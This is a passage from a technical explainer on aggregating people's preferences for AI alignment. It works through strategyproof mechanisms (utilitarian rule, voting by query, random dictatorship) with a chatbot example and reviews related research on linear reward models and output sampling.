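To find a parameter with a given impact $\psi_0$, we tilt the bowl by subtracting $\theta\cdot\psi_0$. At the tilted bowl's lowest point, if it has one, the gradient is zero, so the impact equals $\psi_0$. Far out in any direction $u$, the original bowl rises at the rate $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z|\alpha_z\cdot u|$, which is also the largest value of $u\cdot\psi$ in the zonotope. If $\psi_0$ is in the interior, $u\cdot\psi_0$ is smaller than this rate for every $u$, so the tilted bowl still rises in every direction and has a lowest point. If $\psi_0$ is on the boundary, the two are equal in some direction and the tilted bowl has no lowest point. A model can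 therefore only approach the boundary, by letting its parameters grow without limit. In the example, an impact of ¼ on drugs would require the chatbot to be frank with probability exactly 1, which the logistic function never reaches.

### The utilitarian optimum

Each agent's welfare is linear in the impact $\psi$, so weighted utilitarian welfare is too. It equals $\bar\theta_w\cdot\psi$, where $\bar\theta_w=\sum_n w_n\theta_n$ is the weighted average of the agents' preference vectors. A developer who wants to maximise it can therefore treat the population as one agent with these average preferences and settle each query by the sign of $\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w$. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model with parameter $\nu\bar\theta_w$ approaches this optimum as the scale $\nu$ grows (Proposition 1).

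The average for A, B and C is $(⅓,1)$. Both entries are positive, so the optimum is $(¼,¼)$, with frank answers on everything. A gets welfare 1.5, B gets 0.5 and C gets −1, for a mean of ⅓. On the topic of drugs, the optimum goes against two of the three agents, because A's preference of strength 3 outweighs two opposing preferences of strength 1 each.

The scale of the parameter matters a good deal in practice, as these values for the example show:

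| Scale $\nu$ | Frank about drugs | Frank about politics | Mean welfare | C's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 73.1% | 0.129 | −0.388 |
| 5 | 84.1% | 99.3% | 0.304 | −0.911 |
| 10 | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 0.328 | −0.983 |
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.333 | −0.999 |

If a developer averaged the preference vectors and used the result as the model's parameter, the chatbot would hesitate too much and achieve only 39% of the attainable welfare. Making it more decisive raises mean welfare but makes the chatbot worse for C.

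Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost at scale $\nu$ is at most $2e^{-\nu m}$, where $m$ is the smallest nonzero value of $|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|$ over all queries. In the example $m$ is ⅓, so a scale of 16 guarantees a loss below 1%. If the average agent is almost indifferent on some query, the bound requires a very large scale, which practical limits on parameter size may rule out. An indecisive answer to that query reduces total welfare only slightly, but it may matter a lot to individuals, since the average can be near zero because strong opposing preferences cancel out.

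### How C can manipulate the utilitarian rule

The calculation so far used the agents' true preferences, but if the developer has only their reports, C can do much better by lying. Suppose C reports $(-10,-10)$ while A and B report honestly. The average of the reports becomes $(-2.67,-1.33)$, and the rule makes the chatbot guarded about everything. Measured by true preferences, C's welfare rises from −1 to +1, while A's falls from 1.5 to −1.5 and B's from 0.5 to −0.5, so mean welfare drops from ⅓ to −⅓.

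C can get the same effect without misstating which answers are better, by multiplying the true vector by any number greater than 2. For example, a report of $(-2.1,-6.3)$ keeps the direction of C's preferences and exaggerates only their strength.

Even if a developer rescaled every report to length one, C could gain by misreporting. With honest reports, the chatbot would still be frank about everything. But C could report $(-0.5,-0.87)$, which puts more emphasis on drugs and less on politics than C's true preferences do. C would then win the query about drugs, where the two sides are close, and give up nothing on politics, where C would have lost anyway. C's welfare would rise from −1 to −0.5.

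### How much the linearity assumption covers

All of this depends on utility being linear in the features. This assumption is common in the theory of RLHF. The term *linear social choice* comes from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which studies how to combine rankings when each person's reward for an option is an inner product of this kind. Reward models used in practice often have a similar form. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common type is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal representation of an answer into a score. The score is linear in the features if that representation serves as the feature map.

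A utility can be linear in the features without being linear in the raw attributes of an option. In the earlier example of strictness on a scale from 0 to 10, Ana likes 2 best, and no linear function of the setting has its peak at 2. If her loss is the squared distance from 2, her utility is $-(x-2)^2=4x-x^2-4$. Apart from the constant, this is linear in the two features $x$ and $x^2$, with weights 4 and −1. Ben's weights are 8 and −1, and Chen's are 18 and −1. The theorem applies unchanged to this longer list of features.

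Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest case of the problem. If three options sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle option first. Besides richer features, they consider giving each option its own correction, or slack, which makes every ranking possible. But a developer has no correction for an answer that the model has not yet produced, so only the linear part applies to new answers. Each extra feature also adds a weight that the developer must estimate from a limited number of answers per person. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, the fit improved on both of their measures in only one of their four data sets, as a later section describes.

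Richer features also don't correct a bad rule for combining preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues report a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons can rank option B above option A when everybody prefers A. This can happen even if the reward can be a polynomial of bounded degree.

Interviews about kidney allocation give some idea of the features people would need. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain who they would give a kidney to. Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some considered whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.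 A yes-or-no feature can represent each of these rules, but everyone shares the same feature map, so it has to include every threshold that anyone uses.

A linear model may still predict such people's choices well in practice. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) fitted separate models to 55 people who had made many kidney choices. A logistic model, linear in the attributes, predicted 90% of new choices correctly in one study and 89% in the other. A model that could learn thresholds and some interactions between attributes got 90% in both. The gap was larger for simulated decision-makers programmed to use such rules, with the logistic model at 85% and the more flexible one at 89%.

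The evidence is more limited for language. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward model on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and 62% for a fully retrained GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so this is a weak test of how much linearity reduces accuracy.

Predicting choices is also easier than measuring welfare. The length of $\theta_n$ affects the utilitarian optimum, and researchers infer it from how consistently a person chooses. But someone who finds a case agonising and answers differently each time, as participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues sometimes did, looks in the data like someone who hardly cares. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, six of the 20 people were unsure of their judgments.

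### What richer features can't repair

Some preferences do not fit any utility function over options, whatever the features. Several people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues ignored small differences between patients. Suppose an agent picks the patient who would gain more years of life, but picks whoever has waited longer if the difference is less than three years. Patient P would gain 10 years and has waited 2, Q would gain 8 and has waited 4, and R would gain 6 and has waited 6. The agent picks Q over P and R over Q, because each difference in life gained is only two years. But P would gain four years more than R, so the agent picks P over R. No utility function can produce this cycle. Cousins and colleagues identify the axiom that rules it out. It requires the probabilities of choosing P over Q and Q over R to determine the probability of choosing P over R.

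Another objection is to judging one decision at a time. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking people to compare individual patients confuses means with ends, since people may care about results of the whole system, such as equity or deaths on the waiting list. Suppose each of two hearts could go to a patient from the north or an equally ill patient from the south. Someone who cares about balance wants one heart to go to each region. If a northern recipient is worth $a$ and a southern one $b$, the balanced result is worth $a+b$, which can't exceed both $2a$ and $2b$. Adding up the values of separate decisions therefore cannot represent this preference.

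Zilberstein and colleagues still use linear utilities, but over outcomes of the whole system. They fit these with about 40 questions per participant, and none of the predictors they built from language models was more accurate, even with participants' written explanations. If an outcome is an average over decisions, such as years of life gained per transplant, it is already a coordinate of the impact, and the two approaches agree. Deaths on the waiting list are not such an average, because each decision changes who is still waiting when the next heart arrives.

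Features can also leave out something people care about. Some people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues thought it unfair to consider a patient's criminal record at all. That is partly an objection to the reason for a decision, and no description of the two patients includes the model's reasons. Such omissions weaken the guarantee of strategyproofness, because a proof that honesty is the best policy doesn't help someone who can't report their preferences honestly. If the only feature is the strictness setting, for example, Ben, who wants 4, can report only that he prefers more strictness or less, and neither is true.

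Finally, training may change the features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes training only the last layer of a network, often because computing power or data is scarce, from full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the layers. After full fine-tuning, the model no longer uses the same features that described the options when people stated their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues claim exact results only for last-layer training and leave the size of the error under full fine-tuning for future work.

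Part of the theorem still holds after this change. The zonotope already allows for every combination of choice probabilities, including those no linear model can produce. If people's utilities are linear in the original features, even a fully retrained model can't have an impact outside the zonotope. But the developer can no longer use the theorem to find the parameters that produce a given impact.

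## Which mechanisms are strategyproof when preferences are linear

C could manipulate the utilitarian rule because the rule responds to how strongly people say they feel. To find rules that C can't manipulate, we can treat a mechanism as a map from the reported preference vectors to an impact, or to a lottery over impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues first show that it isn't necessary to consider the whole lottery.

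### Only the expected impact matters

If a mechanism returns a random impact $\psi$ with average $\bar\mu$, agent $n$ can expect welfare

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_n\cdot\psi]=\theta_n\cdot\mathbb{E}[\psi]=\theta_n\cdot\bar\mu.$$

If two mechanisms have the same average impact for every set of reports, they give each agent the same expected welfare from every report, true or false, so either both are strategyproof or neither is. This is the main part of Lemma 1. For example, with equal weights on A, B and C, the average of the three ideal impacts is $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$. The developer can get this average by drawing one agent at the start, by drawing a new agent for every question, or by skipping the draw and making the chatbot frank about drugs a third of the time and about politics two thirds of the time. The agents' incentives are the same in all three cases.

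Unanimity also depends only on the average, even though it requires a certain outcome and a lottery can have the same average as a certain outcome. An agent who is not indifferent about any query has a corner of the zonotope as their ideal impact, and a corner is never an average of other feasible points. For example, the only lottery over the square with average $(¼,¼)$ picks $(¼,¼)$ every time.

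The lemma assumes that agents care only about expected welfare, so it doesn't cover someone who would accept a chatbot that is somewhat worse on average to avoid the risk of a terrible one.

### A menu for each agent

Fix what the other agents report and let agent $n$ try every possible report. The impacts that result are the agent's *option set*:

$$O_n(r_{-n})=\{\bar\mu(r_n,r_{-n}) : r_n\in\mathbb{R}^k\}.$$

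By Lemma 2, a mechanism is strategyproof if and only if each agent has a menu of impacts that depends only on the others' reports, and the mechanism always returns an impact that is best for each agent among those on that agent's menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues take this idea from *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (Barberà and Peleg, 1990).

Suppose first that such menus exist. Agent $n$'s menu doesn't depend on what agent $n$ reports, and the result is always on that menu. An honest report produces the item on the menu that is best by the agent's true preferences, so no lie can do better.

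Now suppose the mechanism is strategyproof, and use each agent's option set as the menu. This set depends only on the others' reports, and it contains the item that the agent's honest report produces. If it also contained an item the agent liked more, the agent could gain by misreporting to get it. Strategyproofness rules this out, so honesty gives the agent the best item on the menu.

C's menus show the difference between the two rules discussed so far. Under random dictatorship with equal weights, when A and B are honest, C can produce four impacts:

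| Impact | C's welfare |
|---|---|
| $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$ | −1/6 |
| $(\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$ | −1/3 |
| $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac14)$ | −2/3 |
| $(\tfrac1{12},\tfrac14)$ | −5/6 |

An honest report gives C the first. Under the utilitarian rule, C's menu includes all four corners of the square. The best corner is worth 1 to C, but an honest report gives C the worst, which is worth −1.

The lemma is a good test of a proposed mechanism, but it doesn't produce a list of mechanisms or a method for finding them. A designer must find menus for which the same impact is the best item on everyone's menu, whatever people report. If A and C both had the whole square as their menu, the mechanism would have to return $(¼,¼)$ for A and $(-¼,-¼)$ for C, but it can return only one impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues, citing a survey by Barberà (2011), say that explicitly listing all strategyproof mechanisms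 is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over finitely many options.

This is consistent with Hylland's theorem, which completely settles the case of finitely many options, but only for rules that satisfy unanimity. Without unanimity, many more rules are strategyproof, and *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Rules for Expected Utility Maximizers* (Barberà and colleagues, 1998) describes a large class of them.

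One simple rule of this kind for A, B and C rescales every report to length ¼ and uses the average of the three rescaled vectors as the impact. Each agent in effect picks a point on a circle. With linear preferences, the best point on a circle lies in the direction of the agent's own preference vector, so it is optimal to report honestly. Unlike random dictatorship, the rule takes into account that C cares more about politics than about drugs. But it is not unanimous. If all three agents had C's preferences, each would get welfare 0.79, although 1 is attainable.

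Feffer and colleagues found a similar kind of averaging easy to manipulate, but the car in their study acted only on the direction of the averaged vector. Here the vector's length also matters. When reports cancel out, the impact shrinks and the chatbot's choices become closer to coin flips. A liar loses more from this than they gain from changing the direction.

### Voting by query

No full list is available, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of strategyproof mechanisms that they call voting-by-issues, called voting by query here. These mechanisms reduce each agent's report to a vote on every query. Agent $n$'s vote on query $z$, $s_{z,n}$, is $+1$ if $\alpha_z\cdot r_n$ is positive, meaning the report favours the first option, and $-1$ if it is negative.

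Each query has an *aggregator* $f_z$, which turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1. The model then picks the first option with probability $(1+f_z)/2$. The designer can choose a different aggregator for each query, but every one must satisfy two conditions. If an agent switches their vote from −1 to +1, $f_z$ must not fall. And if all agents vote the same way, $f_z$ must equal their common vote. The expected impact is

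$$\bar\mu(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,\alpha_z\big].$$

On drugs, A votes for frank answers and B and C vote for guarded ones. On politics, A and B vote for frank answers and C votes for guarded ones. Majority voting therefore makes the chatbot guarded about drugs and frank about politics, with impact $(-¼,¼)$. Other aggregators give quite different results:

| Rule | Frank about drugs | Frank about politics | A's welfare | B's welfare | C's welfare | Mean |
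|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | never | always | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/6 |
| Frank only if all want it | never | never | −3/2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Frank if anyone wants it | always | always | 3/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/3 |
| A decides drugs, C decides politics | always | never | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Average of the votes | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/18 |

The third rule happens to reach the utilitarian optimum, but it would make the chatbot frank about drugs even if A hardly cared about the subject.

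All these rules are strategyproof and unanimous, as Theorem 2 states for the whole family. To prove it, fix the other agents' reports and write out agent $n$'s expected welfare:

$$\theta_n\cdot\bar\mu=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_z)\,(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big].$$

The agent affects each term only through their vote on that query. If the agent prefers the first option, $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$ is positive, so the agent wants $f_z$ as large as possible. Voting $+1$ never lowers $f_z$, so the honest vote is best. If the agent prefers the second option, the same argument works with the signs reversed. A single honest report casts the honest vote on every query, so it maximizes every term and therefore the sum.

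If all reports are the same, then $f_z$ equals the common vote on every query, so the model always picks the option everyone prefers. The result is the ideal impact they all share, so the mechanism satisfies unanimity.

The lies that worked for C under the utilitarian rule, $(-10,-10)$, $(-2.1,-6.3)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, all produce the same two votes as C's true preferences, so they don't change the outcome here. C can't gain by exaggerating because votes don't record how strong a preference is. For the same reason, the rule can't respond to strength even when people report it honestly.

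### Random dictatorship as an average of votes

The last rule in the table is random dictatorship with equal weights. In general, Proposition 2 uses the aggregator

$$f_z=\sum_n\lambda_n s_{z,n},$$

which satisfies both conditions, since the weights are non-negative and add up to one. An agent's ideal impact comes from deciding every query by that agent's vote, so $\psi_n^\star=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z[s_{z,n}\alpha_z]$. If we put the aggregator into the formula for the expected impact, we get

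$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_n\lambda_n s_{z,n}\,\alpha_z\Big]=\sum_n\lambda_n\psi_n^\star.$$

This is the expected impact of random dictatorship with weights $\lambda$. Theorem 2 therefore gives a second proof that random dictatorship is strategyproof.

Majority voting is a different mechanism, even though its impact in the example, $(-¼,¼)$, is exactly B's ideal and so matches the result of a dictatorship of B. If A instead wanted guarded answers about politics, a majority would want them, and the chatbot would go against B. No weights fixed in advance can match majority voting in both cases.

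A designer can also let the weights in the average depend on the query, for example by giving doctors more weight on medical questions and lawyers more weight on legal ones. The rule is still strategyproof as long as the weights don't depend on the reports, but it is generally no longer a random dictatorship with one set of weights.

### Groups that trade votes

The theorem only rules out gains from one agent lying alone, so two agents can still gain by lying together. Suppose three new agents, X, Y and Z, have preference vectors $(3,-1)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-1)$. X cares mostly about frank answers on drugs and Y mostly about frank answers on politics, and each loses the vote they care about by two to one. The chatbot is therefore guarded on both subjects, which is worth −½ to each of them. If X and Y agree to vote for frankness on both subjects, the chatbot becomes frank on both and each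 gets ½.

Random dictatorship has the same weakness. With equal weights and honest reports, X and Y each expect −1/6. If both report $(1,1)$, each expects 1/6, because X gives up a little when the draw picks X and gains much more when it picks Y.

If reports are secret, neither of them can trust the other to keep such a deal. Under majority voting, if Y keeps it, X gets welfare 1 by voting honestly but only ½ by keeping it too. An organised campaign that can check its members' reports doesn't have this problem. In this example the deal also raises mean welfare under majority voting, from −1/6 to 1/6, so it isn't clear that a developer should want to prevent it.

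### From medians to queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe voting by query as the counterpart of the generalised median voter schemes studied by Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti in 1993. These schemes extend the median on a line to several dimensions. Each dimension has its own rule, under which an agent's report on that dimension either moves the outcome towards the report or has no effect. Voting by query allows chance, replaces positions on a dimension with votes on a query, and assumes linear preferences.

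Deciding each dimension separately can produce a combination that is unavailable. For example, a city that votes separately on a new road and a new park may approve both when it can afford only one. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) found that, when the set of options need not contain every combination, the strategyproof rules for generalised single-peaked preferences are generalised median voter schemes that meet an extra condition, the intersection property.

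Voting by query seems to have the same problem. Suppose three agents have preference vectors $(1,-2)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and they also vote on the third query from the previous section, about drug policy, where frankness counts on both features. Majorities of two to one want the chatbot to be frank about drugs, frank about politics and guarded about drug policy. Linear preferences can't produce that combination, because anyone who values frankness on both features must also want a frank answer when both are at stake. A linear model therefore can't learn to give all three answers reliably.

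By the zonotope theorem, the mechanism can match or approach the same impact with other answers. Here the three contributions cancel, so the impact is $(0,0)$. A chatbot that flipped a coin for every answer would have the same impact and would therefore be exactly as good for all three agents. The mechanism therefore needs no counterpart of the intersection property, although the chatbot users get may behave very differently from the one they voted for.

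### Why the classical theorems don't apply

Majority voting by query does not contradict the theorems of Gibbard and Hylland, or the 2002 theorem of Dutta, Peters and Sen, because these apply only to rules that are strategyproof for a much wider range of preferences.

If the only options are the four corners of the square in the two-query example (frank about both subjects, guarded about both, frank about only the first, or frank about only the second), linear preferences allow just eight of the 24 possible rankings. For example, someone whose favourite is frankness about both must have guardedness about both as their least favourite, and can rank the other two in either order.

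Majority voting by query is not strategyproof once agents can have the excluded preferences. Suppose A is replaced by an agent who likes frankness about both subjects best, but who wants above all that the chatbot treat the two subjects alike. B and C both want guarded answers about drugs, so the new agent can't win that vote. They disagree about politics, so the new agent decides that vote. If the agent votes honestly, the chatbot will be guarded about drugs and frank about politics, a mixture this agent hates. The agent therefore gains by lying and voting for guarded answers about politics, which makes the chatbot consistent.

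Switching the answer to one query changes the impact by the same amount, whatever the answers to the other queries are. An agent with linear preferences therefore values that change the same in every case, and has no reason to consider the query about drugs when voting on the one about politics.

Restricting the preferences people can have can remove reasons to lie, so more rules are strategyproof. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) found the same effect on a line, where more rules are strategyproof if people equally dislike points the same distance either side of their favourite than if their preferences are only required to be single-peaked. Suppose a strictness scale has no settings between 4 and 6, and the developer chooses the median of people's ideals, moving it to the nearer end if it falls in the gap. Someone whose ideal is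 4.8, and who supplies the median, gets 4. If only distance matters to them, they prefer this to 6, which is further away. But if they mind leniency much more than strictness, they may prefer 6 and could gain by overstating their ideal.

Voting by query also requires each query to have only two options. Suppose a single query offers three ways to handle a question about drugs, with features $(1,0)$ for a frank answer, $(0,1)$ for an answer with warnings and $(0,0)$ for a refusal. An agent with preference vector $(a,b)$ values them at $a$, $b$ and 0. Suitable values of $a$ and $b$ can represent any utility function over the three options, up to an additive constant that makes no difference. Linearity therefore rules out no preferences over these options, so Hylland's theorem applies and random dictatorship is the only strategyproof and unanimous rule for that query.

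Bahel and Sprumont prove a related result for plans that specify an outcome for every possible state of the world, much as a chatbot's behaviour specifies an answer to every query. When all plans are feasible, a strategyproof and unanimous rule must give, in each state, the favourite outcome of some agent, who may differ between states. In practice a chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible answers, so majority voting may be an option largely because the conventional model limits each choice to two answers.

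Even within the two-option model, strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship are easy to overlook. In the first version of the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the caption of a two-agent diagram describes the line segment between the agents' ideal impacts as the set of expected impacts that strategyproof mechanisms can attain. The current version corrects this to the set that random dictatorships can attain.

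A and C alone show why the correction was necessary. Their ideal impacts are $(¼,¼)$ and $(-¼,-¼)$, so the segment between them is a diagonal of the square. If A decides the questions about drugs and C decides those about politics, the rule is strategyproof and unanimous, but its impact is $(¼,-¼)$, which is off the diagonal. A fair draw between them gives each an expected welfare of 0. Under the split, A still gets 0 and C gets ½. But the developer has to assign the subjects before seeing any reports, and the opposite assignment would leave C with −½.

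## One trained model in place of the lottery

A developer who ran a random dictatorship literally would need a model for every agent. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention that the developer could train a small set of extra weights for each agent on top of a shared network, then pick one set at random when the system runs. This would be cumbersome with thousands of agents. They prove in Theorem 3 that a single model with fixed parameters can have the same expected effect on every agent as the lottery, so separate models are unnecessary.

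### The theorem and its proof

A random dictatorship with weights $\lambda$ has the expected impact

$$\bar\psi_\lambda=\sum_n\lambda_n\psi_n^\star,$$

the weighted average of the agents' ideal impacts. This is the developer's target. If the target lies in the interior of the zonotope of feasible impacts, some parameter $\theta_\lambda$ attains it exactly, and a model with that parameter gives every agent the same welfare as the lottery. If the target lies on the boundary, no parameter attains it, but the developer can get as close as they like.

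The proof starts with the zonotope, which is convex and contains every ideal impact, so it also contains their weighted average. By Theorem 1, the impacts a model can have are exactly the points in the zonotope's interior, and each comes from one parameter in the span of the queries. A model can therefore have the weighted average as its impact if and only if that average is in the interior rather than on the boundary. By Lemma 1, an agent's expected welfare depends only on the expected impact, so such a model gives every agent the same expected welfare as the lottery.

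Suppose the target is on the boundary. A chatbot that flips a coin for every answer has impact zero, which is an interior point. Shrinking the target to $(1-\varepsilon)\bar\psi_\lambda$ therefore moves it into the interior, where some parameter attains it. Since welfare is linear in the impact, that parameter gives each agent $1-\varepsilon$ times the welfare that the lottery would give them. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the impact approaches the target.

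To find $\theta_\lambda$, the developer minimises $\Phi(\theta)-\theta\cdot\bar\psi_\lambda$, the tilted bowl from the proof of Theorem 1. Its gradient is the model's current impact minus the target, so each step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ in proportion to the remaining gap. If the developer does this for every set of reports, the model's impact equals the lottery's, and reporting honestly is each person's best strategy for the same reason as before.

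### The parameter for A, B and C

In the two-query example with equal weights, the target is the average of the three ideal impacts, $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$, which is well inside the square. The first coordinate of the impact is $\tfrac12(\sigma(\theta_1)-\tfrac12)$, so

$$\sigma(\theta_1)=\tfrac12-\tfrac16=\tfrac13,\qquad \theta_1=\ln\frac{1/3}{2/3}=-\ln 2.$$

In the same way, $\sigma(\theta_2)=\tfrac23$ and $\theta_2=\ln 2$. The chatbot with parameter $(-\ln2,\ \ln2)$, about $(-0.69,\ 0.69)$, is frank about drugs a third of the time and about politics two thirds of the time. The agents' welfare matches the average over the three possible dictators:

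| Agent | Dictator A | Dictator B | Dictator C | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/2 | 0 | −3/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | −1 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/6 |

This parameter is far from the average of the three preference vectors, $(⅓,1)$. That average would make the chatbot lean towards frankness about drugs, but the target depends only on the agents' votes, and two of the three vote for guarded answers on that subject.

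### Three procedures with the same average

One draw at the start, a new draw for every question, and the single model all have the same expected impact, but they can look very different to users.

With one draw at the start, A's welfare is 3/2, 0 or −3/2, each with probability 1/3, so its standard deviation is 1.22. With a new draw for every question, A's average welfare over 1,000 questions, half on each subject, has a standard deviation of 0.045. The single model has the same standard deviation here, because it answers each question with the same odds as the per-question draw.

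One draw at the start makes the chatbot consistent, though. It gives the same kind of answer to every question on a subject, and its answers on the two subjects always form a combination that some agent wants. None of the three agents wants frankness about drugs combined with guardedness about politics, but with either of the other procedures, a user who asks one question on each subject gets that combination 1 time in 9. Two users who ask the same question about drugs get different kinds of answer 4 times in 9.

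The single model and the draw for each question also differ once there are more queries than features. Suppose the chatbot again gets questions about drug policy, with query vector $(1,1)$, and all three subjects are equally common. A and B vote for frankness about drug policy and C votes against it. The target becomes $(0,\tfrac19)$, and the parameter that attains it is about $(-0.47,\ 0.94)$:

| Subject | Frank under a lottery | Frank under the single model |
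|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| Politics | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Drug policy | 66.7% | 61.5% |

All three frequencies differ between the single model and the lottery, but the differences cancel in each person's total, so A, B and C get 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3 under both. The guarantee covers only this total. Someone who cares only about the answers on drugs gets a different result from the single model than from the lottery.

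### When everyone agrees on a query

Suppose C's preference vector changes to $(-3,1)$, so C now wants frank answers about politics, as A and B do. In the version with two queries, the lottery is then always frank about politics. The target $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac14)$ is on the top edge of the square, and a logistic model would need an infinite $\theta_2$ to reach it.

In practice this makes little difference. If the developer accepts a loss of 1% of everyone's welfare, the chatbot has to be frank about politics 99.5% of the time, which requires a $\theta_2$ of about 5.3. A loss of 0.01% requires a $\theta_2$ of about 9.9. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss adds only about 2.3 to $\theta_2$.

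In general, the target is on the boundary when, for some direction, everyone with positive weight wants answers that push the same way on every query that counts in that direction. With two queries, only politics counts in the second direction, so agreement on politics is enough. Questions about drug policy also count in that direction, and the new C votes for guarded answers on them, so adding them moves the target back into the interior.

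The single model is now frank about politics 90.8% of the time, although all three agents want it to be frank every time. To compensate, it is frank about drugs 24.1% of the time instead of 33.3%, and about drug policy 75.9% instead of 66.7%. Everyone's total welfare is still what the lottery would give, but a developer who had promised to respect unanimous votes on individual questions would have broken that promise.

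### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The model matches the lottery only if the developer knows the mix of queries in use and has estimated the agents' preferences well, the model answers with the probabilities the developer fitted, and the agents care only about expected welfare.

The mix of queries matters because the single model balances errors on some queries against errors on others. For example, the original C has preference vector $(-1,-3)$. Suppose the developer fits the model for three equally common subjects, but in use 90% of the questions concern drugs and 5% concern each of the other two. If C is honest, the chatbot is frank about drugs 38.5% of the time and C's welfare is 0.048. If C reports $(-3,1)$ instead, that frequency drops to 24.1% and C's welfare rises to 0.120.

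So a wrong estimate of the mix can make the mechanism manipulable. C's false vote for frankness about politics raises $\theta_2$, which also makes the chatbot franker about drug policy. The fit then lowers $\theta_1$ to keep the first coordinate of the impact on target, and C benefits because almost all the real questions are about drugs. A separate draw for each question doesn't use the mix, and under it C would have got 0.092 by voting honestly and 0.042 by telling the same lie. With only the two original queries, the single model is also safe from manipulation, because it matches the lottery on each query.

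### Answering with the fitted odds

Chatbot training tends to make likely answers still more likely. Suppose the developer uses $(-\ln2,\ \ln2)$ as a reward model and trains the chatbot to get the highest score. Frank answers score $\ln 2$ less than guarded ones about drugs and $\ln 2$ more about politics, so the chatbot learns to be guarded about drugs and frank about politics every time. A then gets 0, B gets 1 and C gets −½. Mean welfare rises from 1/18 to 1/6, but C loses the third of the political answers that the lottery had secured. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

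Milder sharpening has a similar but smaller effect. Developers often lower a chatbot's *temperature*, a setting that divides the gaps between scores before the model picks an answer. Halving the fitted temperature lowers frankness about drugs from 33% to 20% and raises frankness about politics from 67% to 80%. B's welfare rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and C's falls from −0.17 to −0.3.

The developer could fix this by resetting the temperature, but there is a second problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it when asked for a single draw. The paper traced the failure to this training by comparing these models with base models, which have not had it. Changing the temperature doesn't repair the failure, because the distribution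 has already collapsed onto one answer.

Further training may help. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned on prompts that name a distribution sampled more accurately, even from kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that lost diversity may come from too little data, and that with enough examples from the target population a model's diversity must approach the target level. None of this work directly tests Theorem 3, which concerns how often a model gives each of two answers across many queries, but it does suggest that a developer should measure those frequencies after all training has finished.

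A general measure of diversity is not enough for that purpose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* uses the probability that two samples match. A chatbot that is frank about drugs a third of the time gives matching answers 5 times in 9, and so does one that is frank two thirds of the time, but A and C would feel very differently about the two. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own measures, which show when a model's outputs narrow but not which perspectives disappear.

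Counting answers directly is easy when the auditor can ask the same question many times. If the chatbot is frank about drugs a third of the time, asking 1,000 times should produce between 304 and 363 frank answers in 95% of audits.

### Risk and estimation errors

The assumption about expected welfare matters most for the choice between procedures. If A dislikes risk, the single model is better for A than one draw at the start, because both give A the same average welfare, but the draw could leave A with −3/2. An agent who hates inconsistent answers may prefer the draw.

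With one draw at the start, reporting honestly is still best even for risk-averse agents, because an agent's report matters only if that agent is drawn. The single model doesn't offer this assurance in general, because its guarantee depends on Lemma 1.

Estimation is probably the hardest condition to meet. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a linear preference vector to each person in four data sets and checked it against choices they had held back:

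| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% |
| Recipients of donated food | 45 | 79.5% |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% |
| Self-driving cars | 69 | 60.1% |

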